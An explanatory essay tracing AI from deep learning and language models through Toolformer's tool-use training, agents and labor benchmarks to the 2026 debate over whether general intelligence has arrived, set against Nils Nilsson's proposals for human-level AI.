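In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a major photograph-labeling contest with a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Both programs were successes of "deep learning", the training of networks with many layers, but each was a performance program in Nilsson's sense, able to do only the task it was built for.

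So Nilsson's diagnosis still fitted the field twenty years after the essay. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) gives a similar account but dates the shift early. He writes that by the end of the 1960s researchers had mostly given up the general goal for specific problems, and later for ones with economic value.

Nilsson had not predicted that neural networks would bring the field back to the goal of human-level AI. In his 2008 lecture he listed six approaches to that goal, including imitating the brain, and told students they would have to wait and see which succeeded. Two years later he noted that, as far as he knew, nobody had used the layered networks of Hinton and others for anything beyond perception. He asked whether such networks could learn to reason, plan and choose actions.

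Developers train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. After a single course of this general training, OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic, often from a few examples in its instructions.

This route is closer to what Nilsson, in his history, calls "learning by reading" than to the staged education he favored. Learning by reading had seemed circular, because reading itself requires common sense. One program he described, TextRunner, avoided the problem by looking only for simple relations. It extracted the triple (Ebay, Founded-by, Pierre-Omidyar) from a sentence about eBay's origins, and it processed 500 million web pages in this way. Predicting the next word avoids the problem differently. The network needs no understanding at the start, because the training software can score even a very poor guess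 against the actual next word.

The result still resembles an educable system in that a single program acquires broad abilities by learning, and people can then train it further for particular work. But Minsky proposed educating a program through a graded sequence of problems, while a language model's first training mixes nursery rhymes with graduate textbooks. Later training is sometimes closer to Minsky's plan, since developers often pick problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model. The abilities also arrived in a different order from a child's. Models could write passable essays before any robot had the dexterity of a six-year-old, one of the starting abilities on the list Nilsson endorsed.

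Roitblat doubts that the machine does much of the learning. People supply the training data, the network's design, the measure of success and the instructions, and in his view the machine only adjusts its parameters, the numbers that set the strengths of its connections. Some of this is no objection to Nilsson, because an educable system is supposed to have teachers. Roitblat's stronger point is that people also choose the problems and put them into a form the machine can solve, as they did when they wrote the table of operators for the General Problem Solver (GPS).

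### How Toolformer learned to call tools

GPT-3 and similar models were poor at exact arithmetic and knew nothing of recent events, although a pocket calculator and a calendar handle both. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a language model to use five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a question-answering system and a translator. The training had four steps:

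1. The model read ordinary passages, along with a few human-written examples of calls to a tool. It proposed places where a call might help and wrote the calls.
2. Software ran the calls and collected the results.
3. The software kept a call only if its result made the next words of the passage easier for the model to predict, by at least a set threshold.
4. The researchers inserted the surviving calls and results into the passages and trained the model further on them.

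The third step uses a "loss", a number that is high when the model gives the actual next words a low probability. For a call at position *i* in a passage *x*, the loss is

*L*(*z*) = −Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *w*<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*(*x*<sub>*i*+*t*</sub> | *z*, the text before it)

where *z* is whatever the researchers show the model in addition to the passage. The weights *w*<sub>*t*</sub> are 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15 for the next five tokens (words or pieces of words) and zero after that, so a call has to help right away. The software keeps the call if

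min[*L*(nothing), *L*(call without result)] − *L*(call with result) ≥ *τ*

where *τ* is the threshold. The minimum is there because a question can hint at the next words even when nobody answers it. The call survives only if the tool's answer helps more than the question alone.

One of Schick and colleagues' passages reads "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", and the proposed call, just before "29%", divides 400 by 1,400. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives "29" a probability of 0.02 with no call, 0.03 with the call alone, and 0.80 with the call and its result, 0.29. If the other words are equally predictable in all three cases, their contributions cancel out and only the first weight matters. With natural logarithms, "29" contributes 1.30, 1.17 and 0.07 to the three losses. The call therefore reduces the loss by about 1.1 from the smaller of the first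 two, which passes a threshold of 1.0 but not one of 2.0. In practice, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 reduced the number of passages with calculator calls from 3,680 to 138.

The trained model had 6.7 billion parameters. On three sets of statements with a missing fact, it beat the best version of the same model without tools by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 percentage points. It also beat GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger. It used the question-answering tool for 98.1 percent of these statements, without instructions on which tool to use.

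Toolformer therefore learned when to call a tool, which one to call and what input to give it. It needed a handful of examples for each tool, whereas the Softbot of 1995 had needed a formal description of each command. But it could not find new tools itself, and adding one required generating more passages and retraining. In the tests it could make only one call per question, so it could not use one tool's output to choose the input for another.

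### Present agents and the habile design

Developers can now add a tool without retraining the model, by describing in ordinary language what the tool does and what inputs it takes. The model writes a call in a fixed format, a surrounding program runs the call and adds the result to the model's text, and the model selects its next step. An AI agent repeats this loop until it finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

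Measured against the steps of Nilsson's habile design, such agents do well, with some gaps:

- **Finding tools.** An agent can search the web or list the programs on a computer. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic released in 2024, it can also ask a service which tools it offers. People still decide what the agent may connect to.
- **Choosing among them.** The model compares the descriptions with the task, so it needs no table like the one for GPS.
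- **Learning to use them.** The model can read a manual or try a command and study the error message. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in June 2026, accepts up to a million tokens of input, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That is enough for several long manuals. But reading a manual does not change the model's parameters, so the agent has to keep notes or read the manual again for the next task.
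- **Using several together.** An agent can take the result of one call into the next and try another tool when one fails. Fable 5 can also start "parallel subagents" to work on parts of a task at the same time, whereas GPS's copies of itself worked one at a time.

Agents also write their own programs when no existing tool fits, an ability that belongs to a later stage of St. Amant and Wood's "tooling test".

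The larger departure from the 1995 design is that the general program now contains specialist knowledge. Nilsson's general program would have called an expert system for a diagnosis, but a language model can attempt the diagnosis itself. Roitblat discusses a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues that compared a language model working alone with two groups of physicians, only one of which could use the model. He attributes the model's advantage to its instructions, which the researchers had refined over many attempts, while the physicians wrote theirs in minutes. Even if he is right, the medical knowledge was in the general model. Similarly, Toolformer had to call a separate translator, but current models translate by themselves.

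Specialized programs still do work that requires exactness, current information or an effect on the world, such as calculating, searching a database or sending a payment. Some of the most demanding tasks use both general and specialized programs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) includes a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in 30 hours, among the new models' results. In a formal proof, every step is written out so that a specialized program called a proof checker can verify it. This arrangement is close to what Nilsson described, except that the general program supplies the mathematics and the tool only checks it.

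### Freelance work, long tasks and robots

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing in use to Nilsson's employment test, though it covers only one part of the economy. It contains 240 real projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took over 100 hours.

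An agent gets the brief and the files. Three people compare its work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate". In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5 percent, or six projects. Reviewers found poor quality in 45.6 percent of the agents' deliveries and missing parts in 35.7 percent. One common fault was an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and reported that it scored 41.3 percent on a high-effort setting, compared with about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

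The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, to 41.3 percent, but that is not the share of jobs machines can do. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that involve talking with the client (such as tutoring), work done in teams (such as project management), and work whose results take time to appear. Freelancers also have to find clients and work out what those clients want, so a machine that finished two-fifths of a designer's projects might be unable to do any of the designer's job without help.

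Current systems still lack many of the abilities needed for the jobs on Nilsson's list. At least nine of the 22 occupations in his 2008 sample are mainly physical: housekeeper, roofer's helper, farm worker, dishwasher, home health aide, small engine repairer, engine assembler, security guard and hand packer. A machine that could do only the other thirteen would cover 59 percent of the occupations, well short of the 80 percent threshold he used when Kruel asked him for dates.

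The index's results also depend on whether projects are counted equally or weighted by dollar value. Manus finished 2.5 percent of the projects, but these made up only 1.2 percent of the total value, $1,720 out of $143,991. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each finished 2.1 percent of the projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858.

The index gives general systems some support on cost, a question that Hayes and Ford's defense of specialized machines had left open. The agents attempted all 23 categories of work without anyone building a separate system for each. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens of output whether it is writing a report or designing a logo.

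METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold rise in a year. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and by the time of the report public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Most of the tasks involve software. Claude Fable 5.2 failed more than half of the freelance projects, even though the median project takes much less than 27 hours, which suggests that skill at long programming tasks carries over only partly to drawing, video and design.

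There is less evidence on the office-robot challenge. In 2025 Physical Intelligence showed that robots running its π0.5 model could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. This meets Nilsson's condition that nobody prepare the building for the robot, but the jobs lasted minutes and he asked for a year. The same year Agility Robotics reported that its humanoid robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers in a Georgia warehouse. Digit worked steadily in an ordinary workplace but did only one task, so its job was closer to a performance program's than to an errand-runner's. Anthropic reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" for its November 2026 models. None of these results shows whether a robot can do whatever the people in a building ask of it.

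### Whether general intelligence has arrived

Early in 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that artificial general intelligence already exists. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarizes their commentary. The four researchers use a common definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. People judge one another's intelligence by conversation and problem solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and the researchers hold that machines should be judged the same way. They say language models have already provided more evidence of intelligence by that standard than we ask of most people.

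They acknowledge that current models seldom set their own goals, but argue that we would call an oracle intelligent if it answered every question correctly, even if it never set a goal. To the objection that models lack bodies, they reply that Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not reduce his intelligence. They also accept that models need far more data than children do, but point out that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year.

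Some philosophers who commented on the Daily Nous post were not persuaded. Tim Maudlin pointed out that an enormous table of questions and answers could in principle pass any typed test without being intelligent. On this view, behavior is good evidence of intelligence in people because we know they produce it roughly as we do. Daniel Story objected that the four researchers define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call it biased to include control of a body in the definition.

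Maudlin's objection has little force against the employment test, which measures only whether the work is acceptable. Story's objection matters more, because the commentary's definition leaves out the jobs of dishwasher and roofer's helper. The four researchers could be right about general intelligence even if machines remained far from Nilsson's goal. The chess example also ignores what he meant by "educable", since a system that needs vast amounts of data for each new job is hard to teach.

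Roitblat disagrees with the commentary. He argued in 2025 that models could repeat known solutions to "insight" problems but could not solve new ones. His example asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard after two opposite corners are removed. Trying every arrangement would take too long, but the answer is no, because each domino covers one square of each color and the missing corners are the same color. A later result counts against his claim about new problems: Anthropic's November 2026 models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, which had no published answers to repeat. Roitblat also argues that people still decide which problems are worth solving, and that argument does not depend on his claim about what models can solve.

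Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the scale on which both sides place machines. They argue that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and that there is no neutral way to combine so many abilities into a single number. They think AI is likely to be "strange", better than any human at some things and prone to errors that few humans would make. A single silly mistake or brilliant result therefore doesn't settle whether a system has general ability. If they are right, Peter Hart's chart of AI's progress by human age was misconceived, because a system can perform like a forty-year-old at diagnosis and like a four-year-old at something else. The employment test is still a practical measure of which work machines can do, but any single score depends on how the jobs are weighted.

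Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) and deny that people are general at all. They argue that evolution fitted humans to a limited set of tasks, and that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, plays poorly compared with an ordinary computer program. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that with limited resources, a system that concentrates on fewer tasks will do them better. Toolformer's results fit this argument, since a small model with specialized tools beat a far larger one without them.

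They quote Nilsson's 2005 essay as an example of a definition that cannot be truly general because it is based on human work. But they note that he wrote of "human-level" AI, not AGI. He can accept that people are specialized and still want machines that do what people do. They propose instead a system that can learn to exceed humans at any important task, judged by how fast it learns. Apart from the aim of surpassing people, this is much like Nilsson's educable system.

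Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed a more direct rival to the habile design. Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University, expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each for a limited task, including services that design and train new services. The collection could do anything people wanted without one general agent in charge. Generality would therefore belong to the whole system and its capacity to produce more services, rather than to the program that uses the tools, as in Nilsson's design. Current practice mixes the two designs. Companies split work among many agents with limited assignments, as Drexler's design suggests, but the same general model often runs all of them.

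### The return to the general goal

Companies eventually took up the goal that Nilsson wanted researchers to return to. DeepMind, founded in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, both aimed at general intelligence from early on. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is close to the employment test. Both efforts began at least fifteen years after Nilsson wrote that the transition was beginning.

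There is little evidence that Nilsson's 1995 essay helped to cause these developments. Its clearest known influence is on St. Amant and Wood and the robot-tool research that borrowed the word "habile". His 2005 paper had more influence, since Adams and colleagues adopted its goal and Goldfeder and colleagues still argue with it. Mazeika and colleagues, whose index most resembles the employment test, do not cite him. Schick and colleagues added tools to a language model for practical reasons: its poor arithmetic, its invented facts and its lack of information about the date. A researcher trying to solve those problems could arrive at the habile design without having read Nilsson.

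By 2026 some of the people doing this work wanted it to go more slowly. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a slowdown, and Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
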